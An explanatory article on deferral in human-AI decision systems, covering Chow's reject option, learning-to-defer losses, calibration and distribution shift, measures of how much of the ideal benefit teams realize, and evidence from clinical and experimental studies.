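# How much of the ideal benefit of deferring to humans AI systems realize

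## What is deferral to a human, and what would an ideal rule do?

In deferral to a human, an AI system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. Online platforms moderate content this way, with a model removing what is obviously prohibited and people judging the ambiguous posts, as Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues describe in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026). Medical researchers have tried deferral on X-rays and mammograms. Deferral is meant to direct human attention to where it does the most good, and how well it does so depends on which cases the system hands over. An ideal rule would hand over exactly the cases that the person would decide better than the system, and real rules only approximate it.

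In breast cancer screening, for example, a neural network scores how suspicious a woman's mammogram looks. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, set two thresholds on such a score. The system files the exam as normal if the score is below the lower threshold, marks it as suspicious if the score is above the upper one, and leaves the decision to a radiologist if the score is in between. The researchers applied this rule to past exams from the German national screening programme, using the verdicts radiologists had recorded at the time without AI.

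On exams from two screening sites that had contributed no training data, the network alone caught 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of normal exams, while the average radiologist caught 87.2% and correctly cleared 93.4%. Together, they beat the radiologist alone by 2.6 percentage points on cancers and 1.0 on normal exams, and the system correctly cleared 63% of exams without a radiologist reading them. The network improved the results despite being less accurate overall because it decided only the exams on which it was more accurate than the radiologist. Researchers call it complementarity when a team does better than either member alone.

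This was a simulation funded by Vara, a Berlin company that employs several of the researchers. The data also included only cancers found by screening, so the results don't count tumours that both original readers missed. Vara has since taken the idea to market. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a September 2026 certification that lets Vara's software report normal screening exams in 32 European countries with no direct review by a radiologist.

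Most other systems have the same parts as the mammography system. A *model* gives an answer for each case and a *confidence score*, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A *rejector* decides whether to accept each answer. The simplest rejector compares the confidence score with a fixed *threshold*. Answering only above a threshold is called *selective prediction*, regardless of who handles the remaining cases. A system *abstains* when it gives no answer of its own on a case. Abstention is called *deferral* when a person, the *reviewer*, then decides the case. The reviewer may also be wrong.

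*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides itself. If 600 of 1,000 answers score above the threshold and 30 of those 600 are wrong, coverage is 60% and the error rate on the kept cases is 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### Chow's reject option

Most work on where the threshold should be traces back to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025). The 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, describes the best possible rule for rejecting a case and relates the error rate to the share of cases rejected.

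Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and abstaining has a fixed penalty $c$. If the model's most likely answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty for answering is $1-p$. The system should therefore answer when $1-p$ is less than $c$, or equivalently when $p$ exceeds $1-c$.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works this out for a yes-or-no question with $c = 0.2$. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8 and "no" when it is below 0.2, and it abstains in between. Whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference, so a good rejector does not need exact probabilities, only the right side of the line. (At $c = 0.5$ or more, abstaining on a yes-or-no question never pays, since the likelier answer always has at least an even chance.)

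Chow's rule is optimal for the problem as stated, but a fixed $c$ gives every abstention the same penalty, regardless of who takes the rejected case or how well that person will handle it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that learning to reject with a fixed penalty is a special case of a broader problem, the case where the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every example. They called the broader problem *learning to defer*, in which the rejector is trained on data about the reviewer's answers as well as the model's.

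A reviewer's error rate usually varies with the type of case. Doctors have specialties, and moderators know some languages and slang better than others.

### The deferral loss and the best rule

To bring the reviewer in, one has to score the whole team. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss for a model $h$ and a rejector $r$ as

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\cdot\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\cdot\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

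Here $x$ is what the system can observe about the case, $y$ is the true answer, $m$ is the reviewer's answer, and $r(x)=1$ means "defer". Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The loss is the team's error rate, counting the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's mistakes on the cases it passes on.

The best rule follows by taking one $x$ at a time, since the choice made at one $x$ has no effect on the loss at another. Suppose the system keeps the case. Its best move is the likeliest answer, and its chance of error is then $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$, one minus the highest class probability. Suppose it defers. The chance of error is $1-P(m=y\mid x)$, one minus the reviewer's chance of being right on cases that look like this one. Deferring is at least as good when

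$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The system should defer when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. A real model may not choose the answer that is actually most likely to be right. In that case, the rule still applies, comparing the reviewer's chance of being right with the chance that the model's chosen answer is right.

Reviewers also take time and money. If each deferral carries a penalty $c$, the ideal rule defers only when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least $c$. For a reviewer who is never wrong, this means deferring when the model's top probability is at most $1-c$, which is Chow's rule again.

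Often the constraint is a quota rather than a penalty for each deferral. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) adds a cap on the share of cases that the system may defer, because the reviewer's time is limited. Each deferral lowers the expected number of errors by the reviewer's probability of being correct minus the model's. Under a cap, the system should therefore defer the cases where this difference is largest, which are not necessarily the cases where the model is least confident.

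Madras and colleagues give the example of a model trained to detect melanoma. The model is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment, so it passes those to a doctor, who may be even less accurate on them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 lesions, where the model's confidence in each group equals its true chance of being right.

| Lesions | Number | Model right | Doctor right | Errors if the model decides | Errors if the doctor decides |
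|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly pigmented | 700 | 97% | 95% | 21 | 35 |
| Faintly pigmented | 200 | 85% | 95% | 30 | 10 |
| Without pigment | 100 | 65% | 55% | 35 | 45 |

The model makes 86 errors working alone, and the doctor makes 90. Under Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$, the model handles every lesion on which its confidence is above 80% and defers the 100 lesions without pigment, which brings the total to 96 errors. Deferral therefore produces 10 more errors than the model alone and also takes up the doctor's time.

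The best rule defers only the 200 faintly pigmented lesions and ends with 66 errors. If the doctor has time for just 100 cases, deferring only faintly pigmented lesions gives 76 errors, 20 fewer than Chow's rule with the same number of deferrals. No confidence threshold achieves 66 errors, because any threshold that defers the faintly pigmented lesions also defers the ones without pigment. A threshold of 90%, for example, defers both groups, 300 cases in total, and gives 76 errors. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, concludes more generally that it can be better to defer cases on which the model is less uncertain, if people outperform it on those cases.

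Even the best rule leaves 66 errors here, and an oracle that could see in advance which answers were wrong would leave fewer.

Someone building such a system has to estimate both probabilities. CoDoC, a rejector from Google DeepMind and Google Research, does this with little data. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), it needs three facts about each past case: the model's score, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, as established by biopsy or other follow-up. From a few hundred such cases, it learns at which scores the model has been more or less accurate than clinicians. In the pattern they show, the model decides cases with very low or very high scores, and the clinician decides those in between. On historic British mammography data, in one scenario, this cut false positives by 25% compared with commonly used clinical workflows,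 without missing any true positives. The team did not test it in live care.

CoDoC would handle the melanoma example, since the three groups have different scores. It would fail if two kinds of lesion shared a score and the doctor were good at one and bad at the other, because it uses only the score to decide whether to defer.

### Advice and combination

Two other ways of pairing people with AI are easy to confuse with deferral. One is *advice*, in which the person decides every case after seeing the AI's answer, as when a radiologist looks at a model's markings before writing the report. The result then depends on how people respond to the AI's answer, and Mozannar and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on it too heavily when it is wrong. That was part of their case for deferral, in which either the model or the human makes the prediction. The mammography study also simulated deferral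 rather than advice, since the simulated radiologist did not see the system's classification of a referred exam. In practice, a service can combine the two by deferring a case and showing the reviewer the model's best guess.

In *combination*, a formula merges the person's answer and the model's into one. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a project that identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) similarly combines sets of candidate answers, and distinguishes this from deferral, where the goal is to choose who decides each case. Leibig and colleagues point out that combination saves a radiologist no work, because the radiologist still has to read every exam.

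Combining what the model and the human know can, however, reach answers that deferral cannot. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task with two binary features and four possible labels, in which the model sees one feature and the human sees the other. In the simplest version, each feature is a fair coin flip and the label records both results. Someone who sees one coin and guesses the other is right half the time. If the model and the human guess independently, at least one of them is right in three quarters of cases, so choosing between their answers can't do better than that. Combining their information gives the right label every time. Ideal deferral only chooses the better of two existing answers, so its benefit may be well below what the model and the human could achieve by working together.

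### Calibration and distribution shift

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Many models are badly calibrated. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight models that take both images and text whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The average stated confidence of one model, MedGemma-4B, was 95%, but it missed more than half of the lesions.

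A model can be perfectly calibrated in the sense above and still give a rejector no help in choosing which cases to defer. This happens if it gives every case the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Squeezing all the scores towards 50% ruins calibration but preserves their order, so a suitably moved threshold would still keep the same cases. Calibration matters more when the rejector compares the model's chance of being right with the reviewer's, because inflating either probability distorts the comparison.

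*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and the cases its developers trained or tuned it on. A new scanner, a new hospital or a change in who comes for testing can cause it. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish abstention on ambiguous cases, where the possible answers overlap, from abstention on novel cases, where the training data were sparse or absent. They list distribution shift as one cause of novelty.

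A confidence threshold that was safe before the data shifted may not be safe afterwards. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested their models on scans from healthy volunteers and from patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour. One model, InternVL2.5-8B, was right on 95.7% of the volunteers' scans and met a 5% error limit without deferring any. On the patients' scans it found only 42% of the lesions, and no confidence threshold could select a set of its answers with an error rate of 20% or less.

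## How can the share of the ideal benefit be measured?

A deferral system can do better than the model alone and still miss many of the cases that it should have handed over. The share of the ideal benefit expresses how close it came. It divides the team's gain over some baseline by the gain that an ideal rule would have made over the same baseline:

$$\text{share of the ideal benefit}=\frac{\text{team}-\text{baseline}}{\text{oracle}-\text{baseline}}$$

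Each term counts the cases that end with the right answer. The team is the system and its reviewer, the baseline is usually the AI or the reviewer working alone, and the oracle is an imagined rule that always makes the ideal choice. The share is 0% if deferral brings no benefit and negative if it does harm. In the melanoma example, Chow's rule raised the model's errors from 86 to 96, while the best rule cut them to 66, so the share for Chow's rule was −50%.

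The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline and oracle. The table shows invented numbers for a system that defers 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| Who would be right | All cases | Cases the system keeps | Cases the system defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 620 | 80 |
| Only the AI | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Only the reviewer | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Neither | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

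The AI alone gets 850 cases right, and the reviewer alone gets 800. The team gets 890 right, because the AI is right on 740 of the cases it keeps and the reviewer is right on 150 of the cases it defers. Deferral gains 40 right answers over the AI alone by correcting 70 of the AI's errors and introducing 30 new ones.

### Three ideals

The *hindsight oracle* is right whenever the AI or the reviewer is right. Here it gets 950 cases right, a gain of 100, and the team achieves 40% of that gain.

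*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) plots this oracle as a curve for a small model that can pass questions to a larger one. The oracle first defers the questions that only the larger model gets right, then those on which the models agree, and last those that only the small model gets right. With the reviewer in place of the larger model, the curve for the 1,000 cases rises from 850 correct decisions to 950 over the first 100 deferrals, stays level for the next 750, and falls to 800 once the reviewer decides every case. An oracle limited to 50 deferrals would get only 900 right, so for a fair comparison the oracle needs the same quota as the system.

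No real rule can be expected to reach this curve, and how far short the best one falls depends on how much luck affects which answers are right. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and their errors are random, independent of each other and of anything about the case. Both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of cases, so the hindsight oracle gets 97% right. But no real rule can beat 85%, because all cases look alike in advance and the AI is the better bet on every one. A system that never deferred would do as well as possible but still score 0%, because the score is a share of the oracle's 12-point gain, which no real rule could achieve any of.

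The melanoma example is less extreme. If the model's errors and the doctor's are independent within each group of lesions, the hindsight oracle makes about 18 errors, compared with 66 for the best rule. Even perfect use of the available information would therefore realize only about 30% of the ideal benefit.

This is why the share should be measured against the *best achievable rule*, the best deferral rule possible with the information available before the decision. Suppose that rule gets 910 of the 1,000 cases right. The team has realized 40 of a possible 60 additional correct decisions, or 67%. But the 910 is an estimate that depends on what information counts as available. If the rejector could read patient records as well as scans, the best achievable rule might get 930 right, and the same team's share would fall to 50%. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent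 Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2015 proposal to judge human-AI collaboration by the information available at the time of the decision.

The *error oracle* knows which of the AI's answers are wrong and defers those first. It makes most sense with a reviewer who is never wrong. Such a reviewer would fix all 90 of the AI's errors among the 200 deferred cases. The AI made 150 errors in total and the error oracle would have deferred every one, so the share is 60%. Deferring 200 cases at random would catch 30 errors, which means that a share of 20% takes no skill at all. (The selective classification gap, a measure for classifiers, also compares a model's ranking of its answers with a perfect one.)

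*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tests a small model on 1,218 prompts and passes its least confident answers to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B-it, in place of a person. The least confident fifth of the small model's answers contained 64 of its 89 errors, which is 72% of the ideal benefit as measured against the error oracle.

The larger model, however, was less accurate on this task than the small one, at 87.5% against 92.7%. It was right on only about 37 of the prompts that the small model got wrong. Deferring a tenth of the prompts raised accuracy to 93.35%, a net gain of about 8 prompts, or 22% of the hindsight oracle's gain. Deferring half lowered accuracy to 87.7%, a share of about −165%. Deferring a random half would have done better, at about 90%. These shares are also unstable because the denominator is only about 37 prompts, and three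 more right answers would have added 8 percentage points.

### The baseline and the cost

A hospital whose radiologists now read every scan would want to compare the team with the radiologists alone. In the example, the reviewer alone gets 800 cases right, so the team gains 90 of a possible 150, or 60%. The match with the 60% of errors caught is a coincidence. Another possible baseline is random deferral. Handing over 200 cases at random would give about 840 right answers, slightly fewer than the AI gets alone, because the reviewer is a little less accurate than the AI.

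| Baseline | Ideal | Team's gain | Ideal gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (850) | Hindsight oracle (950) | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| AI alone (850) | Best achievable rule (910) | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Reviewer alone (800) | Hindsight oracle (950) | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| Random deferral (840) | Hindsight oracle (950) | 50 | 110 | 45% |
| AI alone (850), perfect reviewer assumed | Error oracle (1,000) | 90 | 150 | 60% |

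Research on complementarity often tests only whether the team did better than its better member, which here is the AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that this test doesn't measure the size of the gain or what it took to achieve it. A team with 851 right answers passes, and so does one with 950. Two very poor decision-makers can also pass if together they do slightly better than the better of them does alone.

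The share accounts for the size of the benefit but not for the reviews used to get it. The team in the example uses 200 reviews to gain 40 right answers, or five reviews for each, while the hindsight oracle needs one. If each review counts as a tenth of an error, the team's net gain is 20 and the oracle's is 90, so the share drops from 40% to 22%. If each review counts as a fifth of an error, the team's net gain is zero.

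### Complementarity potential

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) also takes a team that is never wrong as its ideal, but doesn't assume a perfect reviewer. Its *complementarity potential* is the whole error of the better member, or 150 cases in the example, and has two parts. The *inherent* potential is the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong and the reviewer gets right, the same as the hindsight oracle's gain. The *collaborative* potential is the 50 cases that neither gets right alone. The team could solve these only by combining its members' judgments, not by deferral.

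The realized part is the *complementarity effect*, which is 40 of 150 here, or 27%. It has the same two components. The inherent effect is 70, from the errors that the reviewer corrected. The collaborative effect is −30, because this is where Hemmer and colleagues subtract the cases that the better member got right and the team got wrong.

This calculation can make a team look better than it is. Dividing the inherent effect by the inherent potential gives 70%, although the net gain is only 40% of the hindsight oracle's gain. Hemmer and colleagues report this kind of ratio for two experiments in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer as advice, and then gave a final answer.

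In one experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI that had only the listing data. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house. In the other, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with one of two AI models. Both models were wrong on 26.7% of the images, but the researchers had trained one to do well on images that people find hard. The right-hand column shows the net gain over the AI alone divided by the inherent potential, calculated from the reported averages.

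| Condition | Inherent effect / inherent potential | Net gain / inherent potential |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, no photograph | 34% | 7% |
| House prices, with photograph | 45% | 24% |
| Images, ordinary AI | 58% | 30% |
| Images, AI trained to complement people | 89% | 49% |

The conditions rank the same either way, and the complementary AI clearly helped. Teams using it were wrong on 14.6% of images, compared with 24.7% for teams using the ordinary AI. But people overrode or spoiled enough good AI answers to lose about half or more of the benefit.

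### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A system that realizes 40% of the ideal benefit may have lost the other 60% by deferring too rarely, by deferring too often, or by deferring about the right number of cases but picking the wrong ones. The share alone doesn't distinguish between these losses, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate them in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

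Their framework is for advice. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in such circumstances, and picks the one with the higher expected score. That decision-maker's average score is the benchmark, $R$. The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. Guo and colleagues scale all scores so that the baseline is 0 and the benchmark is 1, which is the share formula with a best achievable result as the ideal. (A rejector has to choose before the reviewer has answered, so the best it can achieve may be lower.)

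They then look only at disputed cases, where the person and the AI disagree, and count how often the real decision-maker sided with the AI. $R^m$ is the best score possible for someone who sides with the AI exactly that often but chooses the right occasions. If $B$ is the score actually achieved, the total loss splits in two:

$$\frac{R-B}{R-R_\varnothing}=\underbrace{\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing}}_{\text{reliance loss}}+\underbrace{\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

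In the 1,000-case example, the AI and the reviewer disagree on 250 questions. The system sends 100 of these to the reviewer and keeps 150, the same numbers as the hindsight oracle. Measured against that oracle, its reliance loss is zero, and the missing 60% of the ideal benefit is all discrimination loss. A different system might defer only 50 disputed cases, all of which only the reviewer gets right. It would reach 900 right answers, and its missing 50% would be all reliance loss. This second system needs to defer more, while the first needs to get better at choosing which cases to defer.

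Estimating the benchmark is hard when every case is different, because a single outcome can't show whether the person was more likely to be right or just lucky. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, they let the imagined decision-maker learn from the same outcomes it is choosing between, which turns the benchmark into the hindsight oracle if no two cases are alike. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, let the decision-maker choose once per group, and use held-out data to check that the groups are large enough to keep chance from driving the choice. Grouping cases in the same way by what a rejector can see would give a cautious estimate of the best achievable rule.

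Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with AI help. The teams beat both the AI and people working alone, yet covered only a small part of the distance to the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people followed the AI too often. Guo and colleagues found that they did, but that this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. These figures use the upper bound, so some of that loss is probably due to luck, but the conclusions also held with the lower bound.

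Another experiment involved spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, which left almost no ideal benefit to measure a share of. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes the related criticism that researchers often conflate how people rely on AI with how good the resulting decisions are.

### When half of the answers are missing

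All of these calculations require both the AI's answer and the reviewer's answer on every case. Researchers can collect both in an experiment, but in a working service they see only the answer of whichever one decided. Nobody knows the true answer when the decision is made, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, and in some cases nobody ever learns it.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) frames this measurement as a problem of cause and effect, like judging a drug when each patient either takes it or does not. Deferral is the treatment, and the outcome is whether the final answer is right.

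Developers can often still run the model on the deferred cases. The effect of deferral on those cases is then the reviewer's accuracy minus the model's. In the example, the reviewer gets 150 of the 200 right (75%) and the model would have got 110 right (55%), a difference of 20 percentage points. The team's overall accuracy rises by only 4 points because the system defers only a fifth of the cases. Palomba and colleagues prove that the overall gain equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. The overall gain may therefore be small because the system rarely defers or because deferral hardly improves accuracy on the deferred cases.

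The hindsight oracle's score is still unknown because nobody asked the reviewer about the 800 cases that the system kept. If the true answers are available, one can find the 60 cases among these that the AI got wrong, but not how many of those errors the reviewer would have avoided. If the reviewer would have avoided none, the oracle's total is 920 and the team's share is 57%; if all, the total is 980 and the share is 31%. A service could narrow this range by giving reviewers those 60 cases afterwards, mixed with others so that the reviewers could not guess that the AI had failed.

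Sometimes even the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, because running the model is expensive or its owner will not release them to an auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. Let $K$ be the rejector's score, with higher scores favouring deferral, $\bar\kappa$ the threshold, and $T$ equal to 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect is

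$$\tau_{RD}=\lim_{k\to\bar\kappa^{+}}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]\;-\;\lim_{k\to\bar\kappa^{-}}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]$$

This estimate is the reviewer's accuracy just above the threshold minus the model's accuracy just below it. A positive value means the system should defer somewhat more, and a negative value means it should defer less. The method assumes that neither the reviewer's accuracy nor the model's jumps at the threshold. Data can refute that assumption but can't confirm it. The estimate applies only near the threshold, so it can help set the threshold but can't be used to calculate the share of the total benefit.

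Palomba and colleagues tried both methods on seven deferral systems, using one synthetic and four real datasets. On hate speech, deferring about a tenth of posts raised the most accurate system's accuracy on those posts by 29.5 points, or roughly 3 points overall. On galaxy images, deferring 10% or 20% of cases raised overall accuracy, but the effect on the deferred images was not statistically distinguishable from zero and turned negative when the system deferred more than 30%. On chest X-rays, deferral clearly raised accuracy for male patients, by up to 26 points on the deferred scans, but the estimates for women were smaller and not distinguishable from zero.

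The threshold method worked well on the synthetic data, where the estimated effect was close to zero at the thresholds that gave the best accuracy. On the real datasets most of its estimates were inconclusive, partly because the test sets were small.

Both methods assume that deferring one case has no effect on the outcome of another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows that several plausible models of human behaviour violate this assumption. For example, if a reviewer gets tired, each extra deferral could make them less accurate on the others.

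The same gap in the data appears when asking who benefits from AI help. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants manage stock in a web game. Each participant did any given task either with the AI or without it, so the researchers could not tell whether a particular person working with the AI did better than both that person alone and the AI alone. By comparing the spread of scores in the two conditions, they could still prove that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the task, benefited in this sense.

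### Counting deferrals as correct

Scoring the AI without its reviewer avoids the missing answers. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, credits an appropriate deferral as a correct answer and treats only confident wrong answers as true failures. This is meant to remove a perverse incentive. Standard scores penalize confident and uncertain errors equally, so sounding sure does not lower a model's score.

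In a test of the framework, six frontier models screened 2,729 studies for five systematic reviews, which collect all the research on a question. The model that ranked first on the standard measure, which favours finding as many relevant studies as possible, was among the weakest once confident errors counted against it. It had found the relevant studies by confidently including too many studies overall, and it rarely deferred to humans.

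Such a score is useful for comparing models, but it leaves out what happens after the deferral. If every deferral counts as correct, the system in the 1,000-case example scores 940, for 740 right answers of its own and 200 deferrals, which is the result it would get with a perfect reviewer. The actual team gets 890 right, because the reviewer is wrong on 50 of the deferred cases, including 30 that the AI would have got right. A system that deferred everything would score 1,000, although its reviewer would get only 800 right. A stricter version might credit only the 90 deferrals on which the AI was wrong, lowering the score to 830, but it would still credit 20 cases that the reviewer also got wrong.

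## How much is there to gain from dividing cases between people and AI?

Choosing between an AI's answer and a reviewer's can only help when one is right and the other is wrong, so the ideal benefit of deferral depends on how much their errors overlap. The hindsight oracle gains nothing if the AI and the reviewer are wrong on exactly the same cases, and it makes no mistakes if they are never both wrong.

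The table uses the earlier example of an AI that is right on 850 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer who is right on 800. Their errors overlap most if the reviewer is wrong on all 150 cases that the AI gets wrong, and on 50 others.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Only the reviewer right | Hindsight oracle right | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 150 | 0 | 850 | 0.84 |
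| As in the earlier example | 50 | 100 | 950 | 0.14 |
| Independent errors | 30 | 120 | 970 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 150 | 1,000 | −0.21 |

The oracle's gain over the AI alone is the number of AI errors minus the number of cases that both get wrong. If the AI's error rate is $e_A$, the reviewer's is $e_R$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=e_A e_R+\rho\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_R(1-e_R)}$$

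The ideal benefit can be large even without negatively correlated errors. If errors are independent, the reviewer could fix 120 of the AI's 150 mistakes. But the gain over the AI alone can't exceed the AI's error rate, so it tends to shrink as models improve. If the AI is right on 97% of cases, no reviewer can add more than 3 percentage points.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

In experiments, human-AI teams have on average done worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect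 and 0.5 a medium one. Teams did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, teams beat both, by an average effect size of 0.46. Where the AI did better (249 of the 370 effect sizes), teams did worse than the AI, by an average of 0.54. One group of experiments used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for every task. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, less than the 73% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

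Almost all of this evidence concerns advice, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments fixed in advance who would do which part of the work, and only one of those had the AI hand over whole cases. In that experiment, a 2023 study of image classification by Hemmer and other researchers, the model estimated how people would classify each image. It kept the images on which its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to people. People alone were right on 67% of images, the AI alone on 75% and the team on 84%. Deferral therefore gained nine percentage points over the AI alone, even though the AI was more accurate than the people, a situation in which advice had usually done harm.

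However, one success doesn't show that dividing cases generally helps. The three experiments together gave an average effect of +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the results are consistent with a moderate loss as well as a large gain.

### Disagreements in seven clinical studies

The average from 2024 doesn't show how much the teams could have gained, but this can be calculated for seven medical studies. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. It reports how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred. The fourth column below shows the hindsight oracle's accuracy, calculated from those counts. The share in the last column uses the better member's accuracy as its baseline.

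| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Hindsight oracle | Clinicians with advice | Share of the ideal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76.3% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 77.3% | −21% |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 79.9% | 66.4% | −36% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 78.8% | 77.8% | 95.1% | 88.2% | 57% |
| Bleeding (colonoscopy video) | 73.0% | 83.5% | 92.9% | 77.9% | −59% |
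| Inflammation (capsule endoscopy) | 77.7% | 80.8% | 89.7% | 80.3% | −5% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 82.6% | 80.0% | 94.6% | 84.2% | 13% |
| Colorectal lesions (video) | 76.9% | 72.9% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 33% |

In every study, perfectly choosing between the person's answer and the AI's would have beaten the better of the two by 9 to 16 points. Their errors overlapped more than independent errors would. On colorectal lesions, both were wrong on 13.0% of cases, about twice the 6.3% expected if their errors were independent, while on spinal X-rays the overlap was close to chance. These two studies used real AI tools. The other five simulated the AI, so they are weaker evidence of how often real models and clinicians are wrong on the same cases.

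Teams beat both members only in the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, the same pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues had found. Campagner and colleagues give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a team to beat both members, assuming that clinicians never change an answer when the AI agrees with it. Under that assumption, the team differs from the AI only where a clinician overrules it, so the team beats the AI only if clinicians overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. The team beats the clinicians only if they switch to the AI's answer rightly more often than wrongly. When the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, the condition on overruling is sufficient by itself, and it was not met in any of the four unsuccessful studies.

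The conditions show where a team lost accuracy but not why. Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies overruled the AI too often. In the bleeding study, clinicians stuck to a wrong answer 649 times when the AI was right, but switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 75 times. In the other three, they also rejected good advice at least five times as often as they accepted bad advice. This is the opposite of the explanation the researchers propose, a "dominance trap" in which people rely so heavily on a strong AI that they stop correcting it.

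### When the AI does better alone

People who give an AI's advice a sensible weight can still go wrong if they forget that the advice rests partly on evidence they have already seen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake and works out how strong an AI must be to do better alone than with the person.

In the model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues to an unknown quantity. The *overlap* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. A person who knew the overlap could discount the shared clues, so the AI's answer would never make their estimate worse on average. The person in the model instead treats the AI's answer as independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice, an error called *correlation neglect*.

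Let $\tau_H$ be the *precision* of the person's information, meaning one divided by the variance of its error, $\tau_A$ the precision of the AI's, and $\tau_0$ the precision of what was known beforehand. The expected squared errors of the person alone, the AI alone and the advised person are

$$L_H=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H},\qquad L_{AI}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A},\qquad L_{H+AI}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

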